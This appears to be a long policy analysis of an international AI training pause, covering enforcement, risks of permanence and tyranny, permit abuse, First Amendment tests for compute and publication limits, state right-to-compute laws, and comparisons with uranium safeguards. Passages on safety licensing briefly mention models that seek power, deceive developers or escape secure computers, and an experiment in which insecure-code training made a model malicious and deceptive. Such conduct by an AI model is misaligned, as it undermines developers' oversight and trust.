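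This last problem is more serious for a ban on training alone than for a hardwired pause. Belrose assumes that chips keep improving during a pause, whereas Scher and colleagues would restrict research into faster AI chips and could cap production. The jump would then be smaller, though existing chips would still be available when the pause ended.

Critics picked the historical cases as illustrations, so the cases show that both outcomes are possible but not how likely each is. Cloning is also an imperfect comparison because few companies lose much money when governments forbid it, whereas AI companies, their investors and the armed forces would press hard for an end to a pause. Carlsmith thinks an international halt could hold for at least a few years but doubts it could last for decades. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that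 its own proposed deal would dissolve or weaken significantly by around 2040.

The fear that a ban will collapse is consistent with the fear that it will be permanent, because governments could give up the ceiling on training while keeping the chip register, the inspectors and the power to refuse sales. The public would then still be subject to the controls without getting any of the protection.

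Supporters can offer a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, but Germany's experience shows that a deadline doesn't guarantee an end. The default matters in a treaty that gives the United States and China each a veto. If the halt lapses unless both renew it, either country can end it. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, so either country could presumably prolong the halt by blocking a decision to lift it. The other could still withdraw, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters.

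The list of conditions for lifting a pause can also grow. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may want to see progress on unemployment, concentration of power and misuse before allowing development to resume. These are reasonable concerns, but no government will declare unemployment solved. A halt imposed to prevent extinction could therefore continue for reasons that would not have justified imposing it.

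Carlsmith warns against requiring something like a formal proof of safety and proposes weighing the harms and benefits of further delay. He assumes that an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Safe superintelligence might remove both risks, so delaying it could prolong them. On these assumptions, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

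Under this test, a pause is justified only while research is making AI safer fast enough. This addresses the fear that a pause will become permanent better than a promise to stop when everyone feels confident. However, the test leaves out the loss of freedom, and counting it would raise the benefit needed to justify a pause. The test also requires an honest estimate of the remaining danger, and the officials who make that estimate may owe their jobs to the pause.

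### Global enforcement

Belrose thinks governments are unlikely to establish a global pause that achieves its aims. She also thinks that even if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

One argument that compute limits would fail is that countries could gain by staying out of them. Governments have tried for years to get rid of tax havens, but a small country can still gain by offering low taxes. The rewards for hosting the world's best AI could be much greater. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development. A state can do much to control use within its borders, but it can't limit what AI is capable of when researchers in dozens of countries publish their methods and sell computing power to each other's companies. Success with rules on use is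 therefore weak evidence that rules on development would work.

Hanson argues that the rules would have to keep expanding. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year (the range is threefold to thirtyfold). At the tenfold rate, answers that cost $1 million now would cost $1,000 in three years. More countries and companies could afford any given level of ability, so regulators would have to oversee more and more of them. He also sees no clear boundary between AI and other software, and thinks an agency could eventually supervise most computing.

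Hanson thinks such a regime would in effect need a world government. Countries have mostly allowed global regulators to "scold or nudge" but not to compel. He adds that regulation works best against harms people have already seen and in industries that change slowly, whereas supporters of a pause fear fast-changing AI and harms no one has yet seen.

Hanson's tenfold yearly rate describes the falling cost of using AI, so it probably overstates how fast a limit on training would have to tighten. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. Over five years, the compute needed would still fall by a factor of about 240, compared with 100,000 at Hanson's rate.

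Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the most direct defence of global enforcement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He accepts that his proposed treaty rests on force, including an airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails. But he says people can predict and avoid lawful force, at least in a well-run state, for example by paying their taxes. In the same way, a country that knows the limit on chips can avoid force by staying within that limit.

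Yudkowsky also argues that the law would have to be global. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would generally leave the matter to them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can make its own rule. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world, so he thinks only a treaty can address that risk.

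This answers the claim that a treaty is tyrannical simply because it relies on force, which every law does. It leaves open whether the people in charge would abuse their position. Yudkowsky himself says that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest. Some rules in a pause are also less predictable than others. An owner can count chips, but a researcher may not know whether officials will treat a new idea as banned.

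Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, each country would enforce the rules at home with its own police and intelligence agencies. This would avoid putting all the power in a single world government, but it would give an authoritarian government a respectable reason to watch its own researchers and companies.

A commenter on Belrose's essay objected that supporters want a stop-gap that leads to stronger international regulation, not just a brief pause by a few countries. Such regulation would reduce the risk of evasion, but the stronger it became, the more Belrose's fear of tyranny would apply.

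The choice between tyranny and failure becomes harder to avoid as a pause goes on. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If this continued while the leading developers made no progress, a hidden project with 10% of a leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He expects a pause to slow the improvement in methods but not stop it.

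Countries might enforce a halt for a few years mainly by monitoring chips. To keep it going for decades, they would have to police research, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this could require "much scarier" than controls on compute. Scher and colleagues hope to keep their methods non-invasive, but a country that suspected its rival of secretly developing better algorithms would probably want much more access than such methods allow.

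A failed pause would also harm liberty. If democracies stopped while authoritarian countries continued, the authoritarian countries could gain lasting military and economic dominance. Leicht expects a pause by the United States alone to drive money and talent abroad, where American voters would have no say over the technology. This objection applies to a domestic pause that merely promises a treaty later, but not to a treaty with working verification.

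### Exceptions and permits

Koopman and Frazier argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* (2026) that limiting computing power rations progress "through politics" and puts whoever controls permits in charge of the rationing. They were writing about the federal bill for a data-centre moratorium, but their point applies to any limit strict enough to need exceptions.

If officials exempted medical technology, for example, other companies would describe their own work as medical, and someone would have to decide who was telling the truth. Large companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists to seek an exemption, while a small laboratory may give up. Even honest officials would gain influence, because a company waiting for an exemption has a reason not to criticise them.

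The politics of passing a pause could add more exceptions. Leicht points out that people worried about jobs, wealth and the environment have larger lobbies than those worried about catastrophe, so they would have more control over the final text. Legislators might restrict the release of new models but not what companies develop internally, which would leave those companies with access to the best AI and the public without it.

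Supporters can reply that a fixed limit still leaves officials less discretion than licensing does. This reply has force if the limit has no exceptions, but each approval or exemption the law allows weakens it.

The threat to liberty also depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on each training run applies equally to everyone, and no one has to allocate chips. A cap on the total number of chips makes them scarce. If chip makers sell to the highest bidder, the richest companies will take most of the supply, while officials who allocate the chips can reward their allies. A moratorium on new data centres would mainly favour the companies that already own them, without any official choosing those companies.

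### Rules that could bind the authority

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, setting expiry dates for powers and requiring transparency. Scher and colleagues similarly mention multilateral control, narrow powers and openness. They note that the American government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts publication of some nuclear research. These precedents show that such powers can exist in a democracy, but the nuclear powers cover a much smaller part of the economy.

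General promises of this kind are less useful than specific rules for each decision. The draft agreement leaves officials several choices that tighter rules could limit:

| Power | Possible abuse | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Approving training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Delaying a critic's project | Automatic approval after a deadline unless officials give written reasons |
| Granting exceptions for safe uses | Exempting a friendly company | A published list of exempt uses, open to anyone who qualifies |
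| Consenting to chip transfers | Holding up a sale | A short deadline and a right of appeal |
| Changing a threshold for up to 30 days | Renewing the change again and again | A ban on renewal without a vote |
| Classifying research as banned | Suppressing a rival's work | Review by outside scientists |

Each safeguard has a drawback. Automatic approval could let a dangerous run through if inspectors were overworked. Developers can learn from published exemptions how to describe a project so that it qualifies. Outside reviewers of banned research would have to learn the ideas that the ban is meant to contain.

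Courts could enforce some of these rules. An American company could sue a national agency that ignored a deadline, and state right-to-compute laws, such as Montana's, may give the company further arguments. But judges find it hard to review a decision when the government keeps its reasons secret for national security reasons. No court would have authority over the Executive Council, and Chinese courts are unlikely to overrule their government on a matter this important.

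A government that wants more power can repeal the safeguards. Critics of Plan A made this point about its privacy rules, and it applies equally to a pause. Sunset clauses and rights of appeal make abuse slower and more visible, which helps in a country with a free press and competitive elections but helps less in countries without them, where people most need protection.

The choice of technology may therefore matter as much as the law. If chips needed renewable licences to run, a government could shut down one newspaper's computing by refusing a renewal. Inspectors who visit registered data centres and count the chips are more intrusive day to day, but to single out a customer they would have to seize equipment or order the operator to act, and other people would know. Replacing the inspectors with controls that could disable chips would reduce this daily intrusion but leave owners less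 protected from whoever operated the controls.

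## Whether American free-speech law would treat the limits as content-neutral

How far American courts could restrain a compute authority depends largely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Judges are very suspicious of rules that depend on what people say and much more lenient towards content-neutral rules, which don't. Supporters of a pause would therefore like courts to see its limits as content-neutral. Putting the limits in a treaty wouldn't avoid the issue, because the Supreme Court has long held that a treaty can't override constitutional rights.

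### The tests courts apply

A rule is content-based if it treats messages differently because of their subject or viewpoint. In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona town's rules that allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, and few survive it. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the rule restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Federal courts have blocked laws in Hawaii and California against deceptive AI-generated election material because the laws might also deter parody and satire, as Curl and Rozenshtein recount in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

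Content-neutral rules that restrict speech face intermediate scrutiny. One version of the test comes from United States v. O'Brien (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under a law against destroying the cards. The test has four steps:

1. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule.
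2. The rule must further an important or substantial interest. In O'Brien's case this was a draft system that ran smoothly.
3. That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression. The law applied equally to someone who destroyed a card in private.
4. The rule must restrict speech no more than is essential to the interest.

The Court has since relaxed the last step. The government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive rule, as long as its rule doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

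Many general rules on conduct get no free-speech review, even when they affect speakers. In Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The owner argued that the closure would stop the shop from selling books. The Supreme Court declined to apply the O'Brien test, reasoning that prostitution was the reason for the closure and that the owner could sell books elsewhere.

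But a rule on physical goods can violate the First Amendment. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publishers used, exempting the first $100,000 worth each year. Only 11 publishers had to pay in 1974, and one newspaper company paid about two thirds of the total. In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press, and within the press a few large publishers. The Court did not require proof that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone.

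Compute limits could resemble either case. Arcara suggests that a government may regulate chips as it regulates buildings, but Minneapolis Star suggests that it may not single out the materials speakers need. The Court did not settle the boundary in TikTok v. Garland (2025), when it upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose its American distribution. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They treated the law as content-neutral because the government feared that China would collect data on 170 million American users. They then applied intermediate scrutiny and gave weight to Congress's predictions about national security. They noted that the Court had never clearly explained when a rule on non-expressive activity deserves closer review because it falls mostly on speakers.

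### Software, weights and the output of models

Around the turn of the century, three appeals courts considered whether software is speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a panel ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to exchange ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another court agreed that source code is speech but said judges should also consider what the code can do.

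Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) is more useful to a government that wants to restrict AI. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order to remove the program. It considered the order content-neutral because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not the information its code conveyed to readers.

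The most detailed application of these cases to AI comes from Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty, so he has an interest in finding that restrictions are lawful, but the analysis is unfavourable to part of his own plan. The authors reach a different conclusion for each part of an AI system:

- Hardware falls outside the First Amendment.
- Algorithms for training and running models are probably protected speech, since people write them, discuss them and learn them at university.
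- Weights are probably not. Nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one, and the numbers instruct a machine instead of informing a person.
- A model's output is probably protected as the speech of the person using the model. The model itself has no right to speak.

The conclusion about weights is the least secure. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and read Bernstein as denying it protection. But the panel left that question open because Snuffle did not involve object code. The judges in Corley, however, said that a novel written in object code would be as protected as one in English. Although a file of weights differs from a novel, researchers do publish weights so that others can study and alter them, which is close to how cryptographers use source code.

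Mark and Scher also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design has both expressive features and purely functional ones, such as lift shafts. They acknowledge that critics may find the two harder to separate in a language model, because its function is to produce language.

Others would protect AI more broadly. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct. The Cato Institute goes further and calls AI tools themselves speech, because they reflect their developers' views and choices.

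Courts have been more cautious in two cases, neither of which concerned model weights. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. In August 2026, a court in San Jose refused to block a California law on social-media feeds. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the judge accepted that the First Amendment protects blocking posts but did not accept that it protects recommending them.

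No court appears to have decided whether publishing weights or training a model is protected speech. Judges have ruled on training in copyright cases, but those rulings mainly concerned fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in late October 2026, Vagle called the status of weights unclear but recommended that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections. The government's restriction of Claude Fable 5 could have produced a test case, but the restriction ended after 18 days.

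### A cap on chips and a ceiling on training

To see how the tests might apply, suppose an American university laboratory owns 1,000 H100s. It wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months, publish the weights, and write a paper about a cheaper training method it has discovered. Congress then passes five rules that interfere with these plans.

The laboratory's case would be weakest against a rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100s outside a registered facility. Owning a chip expresses nothing, the rule covers chips for weather forecasting as well as chatbots, and inspectors can enforce it by counting chips. A court that followed Arcara would not apply a free-speech test.

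The laboratory would rely on Minneapolis Star, arguing that AI chips are the ink and paper of a language model and that the exemption for small owners puts the burden on a few speakers. The government could answer that the chips have many other uses, and that it exempts small owners because they can't train dangerous models in a reasonable time. That reason has no equivalent for newspapers, since a big newspaper's ink is no more harmful than a small one's.

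This answer would be less convincing if the cap were so high that it applied to only a handful of AI companies. A cap that high would intrude on fewer people, but its opponents could more easily portray it as an attack on particular speakers.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training is more open to challenge, because training produces something that people use to speak. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. In 2012, an appeals court sided with people who wanted to record police officers in public, reasoning that the right to publish a recording includes the right to make it. The laboratory could likewise argue that the right to publish a model includes the right to train it.

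If a judge accepted it, the O'Brien test would probably go as follows.

**Power.** Congress may regulate interstate commerce, which includes the trade in chips and cloud computing.

Courts have accepted road safety and saving energy as important government interests, so Mark and Scher expect them to accept the prevention of an AI catastrophe. But the government would also have to show that the danger is more than conjecture and that the ceiling would reduce it. Experts disagree about the danger, and a judge might doubt the benefit if China kept training. TikTok v. Garland helps the government because the Supreme Court deferred to predictions about a foreign threat.

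Whether the limits are unrelated to suppressing expression depends on which danger Congress names. Fears that AI will escape human control or attack computer networks concern what models do. But if Congress fears propaganda or politically biased answers, it is concerned with the content of models' output, and a court could apply strict scrutiny even though the ceiling is only a number.

The laboratory would argue that the ceiling is too broad because it also stops harmless models. The government would reply that nobody can reliably tell in advance which large models will be harmless, and that the laboratory can still train smaller models and use existing ones.

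The ceiling would probably survive, though less certainly than the cap on chips. Exceptions would make it more vulnerable. Scher and colleagues' draft lets officials exempt medical technology, for example, so an official might have to approve a model trained on medical papers and refuse an equally large one trained on political speeches. The laboratory refused could then argue that the rule favours one subject over another. It wouldn't necessarily win. In City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising (2022), the Supreme Court held that a rule on billboards was content-neutral even though officials had to read a sign to apply it, because they read it only to find out whether it advertised something located elsewhere.

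### Bans on publishing weights and research

Now suppose the laboratory has already trained the model, and Congress forbids it to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is still an amount of computation, and inspectors still don't need to examine the model's output. But the government is now forbidding publication, and courts presume that an order stopping speech in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional.

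If weights aren't speech, this presumption doesn't apply and the ban should survive easily. If they are, the government's best precedent is Corley, since it would be restricting the file because of what the file can do on a computer. The government could add that no one can recall published weights, so punishing the laboratory afterwards would come too late. The laboratory could also still describe its model in a paper or let people use it online, which helps the government because a neutral rule must leave open other ways to communicate. The government would have a harder time defending the ban if it already had a less restrictive way to prevent the same harm.

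The laboratory's strongest case is against a ban on publishing its paper. Scientific writing is clearly speech, and officials can't tell whether a paper describes a more efficient training method without reading it. Supporters want the ban because better methods would undermine any fixed ceiling, but that reason concerns what readers would learn from the paper.

Mark and Scher conclude that an order enforcing such a ban would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Nixon administration failed to meet that standard when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Labelling research as classified would not be enough, because the government would still have to enforce the label against a publisher.

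The government has met the standard at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order. The case offers limited support for an AI research ban. The judge knew what hydrogen bombs could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. Any harm from a more efficient training method would also be less direct, because someone would still have to obtain the chips, train a model and lose control of it.

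The government might have a stronger case if it punished publication afterwards instead of blocking it. It would then face strict scrutiny, and could cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress bar an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations on the government's terrorism list, without proof that those organisations were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts can accept speculative future harms as a compelling interest. But the Court stressed that the law covered only work coordinated with those organisations and left people free to speak independently, as a computer scientist does when publishing a paper for everyone.

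Congress could narrow the ban to experiments by prohibiting certain training methods from being run on more than 16 chips. This rule would regulate conduct and still let the laboratory write about the idea. It would be much easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't keep the idea from people in other countries.

### A licence that depends on what a model can do

The last rule lets the laboratory train and publish its model if the model passes a safety test. It is the only one of the five that could allow a harmless large model, but it is also the hardest of the hardware-related rules to describe as neutral, because officials have to question the model and judge its answers. If they refuse a licence because the model explains how to make a virus more contagious, they are restricting information because of its content.

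Mark and Scher suggest that most safety tests concern conduct, such as seeking power or deceiving developers. They contrast this with the refusal of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They accept that the boundary between conduct and speech is hard to draw because current models act mainly by producing text. A safety rule that requires a change in training could also unintentionally change what a model says about politics. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code.

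The courts might therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to a test of whether a model can break out of a secure computer, and strict scrutiny to a test of what it will say about viruses. The second test could survive strict scrutiny if it covered only a short list of extremely dangerous information, but a vague test for "harmful" answers would probably fail. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates fake nude images, illustrates the risk of a broad definition. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban, and Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who dislikes the technology, called the ban clearly unconstitutional.

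A licensing system for speech must also have clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal. Mark and Scher think a well-designed system for AI could meet these requirements, but the draft agreement would have trouble doing so. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and an American judge could not order the Chinese inspector to approve a run. If courts treated training as speech, the joint-approval rule could be harder to defend than the outright prohibition above 10²⁴ FLOP.

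| Rule | What officials must examine | Likely test | Laboratory's chance of defeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip ownership | Number and location of chips | None, or intermediate scrutiny | Low |
| Ceiling on training FLOP | Amount of computation | None, or intermediate scrutiny | Low to moderate |
| Ban on publishing weights above a threshold | Compute used, and whether the file is public | None if weights aren't speech, otherwise intermediate scrutiny or the rules on prior restraint | Moderate |
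| Ban on publishing more efficient training methods | The ideas in a paper | Strict scrutiny or the rules on prior restraint | High |
| Licence based on capability | What the model does and says | Intermediate or strict scrutiny, depending on the test | Moderate, and high if the standards are vague |

These are forecasts, because the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech or on the output of language models. The order of the entries is more reliable than any individual entry. A pause that limits chips and training is fairly secure legally, but a court could strike down the research ban meant to keep those limits effective.

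### State right-to-compute laws

State law can protect people where the First Amendment doesn't. After the Supreme Court ruled against the bookshop in Arcara, New York's highest court protected it under the state constitution, because officials hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. Some state legislators now want similar protection for computing.

Montana passed the first such law in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local governments may restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The law defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not a rule is content-neutral.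 If Montana adopted the example's chip cap, it would have to meet a much harder test than federal judges would probably use.

The law has several gaps. Its list of compelling interests includes fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, so a county could still act against a noisy data centre. The list isn't exhaustive, and a state could argue that preventing a catastrophe belongs on it. A legislature might also claim that training above its ceiling no longer counts as one of the law's "lawful purposes", though a court would probably reject that reading because it would make the law useless. The legislature could also repeal the law or pass an exception.

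Barkley and Chinault, who work at the pro-technology Abundance Institute, want more states to follow. They argue that governments should regulate harmful conduct, not computing capacity itself. They object even to thresholds meant only for the largest developers, because governments could later use them as a precedent for regulating a family's home server. Supporters of a hardwired pause prefer to limit capacity, which doesn't require officials to examine conduct.

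According to Gizmodo, critics warn that right-to-compute laws could mainly benefit large corporations by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Montana's version closely follows a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for state legislators.

Montana was still the only state with such a law when Barkley and Chinault surveyed the field in 2026, and the bills they describe elsewhere have made slow progress:

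| State | Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | The House killed it on 7 January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | The House passed it in March 2026, and the Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Ohio | HB 392 | A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026, with no vote by the full House recorded since |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to a House committee |

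LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) and the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) record the two New Hampshire outcomes. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* uses a test like Montana's and explicitly covers developing AI as well as owning computers. But it binds only state agencies and local governments, so Ohio's legislature could still pass a pause.

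None of these laws could stop a valid federal pause. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Montana's act states that it doesn't override federal laws. Montana could still refuse to help, because the federal government can't order state officials to enforce its rules, and federal inspectors would then have to find the chips without the local police.

The pause would first have to be valid federal law. Since West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear permission from Congress before they decide questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license AI models or classify AI research. They also reject the Defense Production Act as a basis, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict access to them. A pause imposed by executive order would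 have a much weaker legal basis than one enacted by Congress.

### Why a neutral rule can still cost a lot of liberty

The First Amendment tests are designed mainly to detect discrimination between speakers or messages, so a severe rule can pass them easily. In Arcara, New York could shut a whole bookshop without any free-speech review. In Minneapolis Star, the Court rejected a tax because it singled out the press, even though it may have cost the newspaper less than an ordinary sales tax would have.

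The same pattern gives lawmakers an incentive to write blunt rules for AI. Suppose the laboratory's model is designed to translate endangered languages and poses no danger. A capability licence would let the laboratory show this and publish the model, but the government would have to defend its tests in court. A flat ceiling would restrict the laboratory more, but would be easier to defend because it would stop the model without anyone examining it.

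Content neutrality also offers little protection to people who lose something other than speech. If a hospital can't get a better diagnostic model, or a company has to give up its cluster, a court will usually ask only whether the government had a rational reason for the rule. Mark and Scher think the due-process objections to AI licensing are negligible. Owners could demand compensation if the government took their chips, but the public wouldn't be compensated for models that developers never trained.

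## How the limits compare with rules on uranium, phosgene and driving speeds

A court can find a rule neutral without considering how much it burdens people, so it also helps to compare a hardwired pause with limits people already live with. Supporters often point to uranium when critics call chip controls draconian. Phosgene, a poison gas that factories make in bulk for plastics, and speed limits are equally useful comparisons. The relevant questions for each are what officials count, where the threshold is, whom officials watch, what ordinary people are still free to do, and how much privacy they lose to enforcement.

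### How inspectors keep track of uranium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise this share by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Most power stations need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while bombs generally use about 90%. The same centrifuges can make both, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* explains, so a plant built to make power-station fuel can also serve a weapons programme.

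Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit its inspectors. The inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If the measured stock is 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Some may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or someone may have taken it. Inspectors use seals, cameras and laboratory samples to help them work out which explanation is right. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks they look for, including dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection.

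The agency plans this work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 8 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how small a loss they must be able to notice. It doesn't limit how much material a country may own, and a country may have hundreds of significant quantities if it declares them. Inspectors set the deadline for noticing a loss by how quickly a country could turn the material into bomb parts, which would take about 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, according to a report on Iran by the IAEA (2025).

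The system for checking nuclear sites is fairly small, even worldwide. In 2024 the IAEA carried out a little over 3,000 checks at about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

Chips would be easier to count than uranium because each one is a whole object with a serial number, so inspectors wouldn't have to argue about measurement errors. But Sastry and colleagues point out that, unlike uranium, a smuggled chip doesn't give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a port.

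### What Americans may own without asking

American law places few restrictions on people who hold small amounts of uranium. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unimportant quantities of source material*, anyone may own ore as long as they don't refine it. They may also own any mixture that contains less than 0.05% uranium or thorium by weight, and old glassware, glazed plates and camera lenses with much higher concentrations.

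Companies, universities, hospitals and public agencies have more freedom than individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Small quantities of source material* gives them a general licence without their having to apply. They may have up to 7 kg of natural or depleted uranium and thorium at a time, with no more than 1.5 kg in a form that spreads easily, such as powder. Enriched uranium falls under separate, stricter rules.

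The government doesn't closely track people who hold small amounts of uranium. When the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, revised its rules, it said it needed to understand how people were using this uranium and in what quantities. It was concerned about poisoning and radiation, since nobody can make a bomb from a few kilograms of natural uranium.

The 16-chip allowance in Scher and colleagues' draft resembles the uranium allowance but leaves a smaller margin. More than 1,400 organisations would have to pool 7 kg each to collect one significant quantity of natural uranium, and they would still need an enrichment plant. Ten owners of 16 chips each would need only a few months and a good way to train over the internet. The uranium threshold also stays the same because physics fixes how much a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

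### Why nobody watches electricity customers

Sastry and colleagues give the most detailed comparison with uranium. Miners dig up ore, a mill turns it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant makes it into fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and data centres use the chips to train models. Both chains are slow and expensive, and officials can monitor them at several points.

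The chip industry has fewer companies to monitor than the nuclear industry. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

Sastry and colleagues also find the record of nuclear controls encouraging. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, no terrorist has used one, and reactors have produced a great deal of electricity. The researchers concede that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the controls, and that governments built these controls over decades in response to crises. Supporters of a pause want stricter controls in place before the first AI catastrophe, which is politically much harder.

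Critics reply that the comparison leaves out the people who use the product. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and only electricity is a general-purpose technology. A government can control uranium from the mine to the reactor without knowing whether a household uses its power to run a washing machine or print a political leaflet. AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, so, they argue, the government can't control them as strictly as supporters want without intruding on everyone who uses computers.

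The objection carries some weight because one critic who makes it helped advise the American government on chip export controls. That critic spent months looking for a way to detect only the excessively dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there was probably none. The critic accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers, and objects only to severe controls.

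The comparison with electricity applies much better to some limits than to others. If officials count the chips in a data centre and let the owner use them freely, a cloud customer is in the same position as an electricity customer. But the draft agreement allows inference and forbids large training runs, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing. An electricity regulator would face the same problem if it had to make sure that no customer was enriching uranium.

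An electricity customer could be enriching uranium, since centrifuges run on electricity. The power regulator can ignore this because a bomb-maker also needs uranium and centrifuges, which other officials control. AI training has no second physical ingredient to control, so all the restrictions must apply to the chips and the people who use them.

Better technology could narrow the gap. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The method would suit a rule that idle chips must stay idle, but it would be less useful under a pause that allows inference, because a chip answering customers' questions is also busy.

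There is also no nuclear equivalent of publishing a model's weights. Sastry and colleagues observe that information about weapons design is often not enough for a country to build a bomb. Someone who has a model's weights, however, can skip training, which is the expensive part. Uranium controls therefore still work after a weapon design leaks, but controls on training don't stop people from using a model whose weights are already out. So chip controls alone can't limit AI as effectively as uranium controls have limited nuclear weapons.

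### Breakout time and the Iran deal

In September 2026 a proposal for an AI pause borrowed a more specific idea from nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped keeping to its limits. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was meant to make this period long enough for others to notice and respond.

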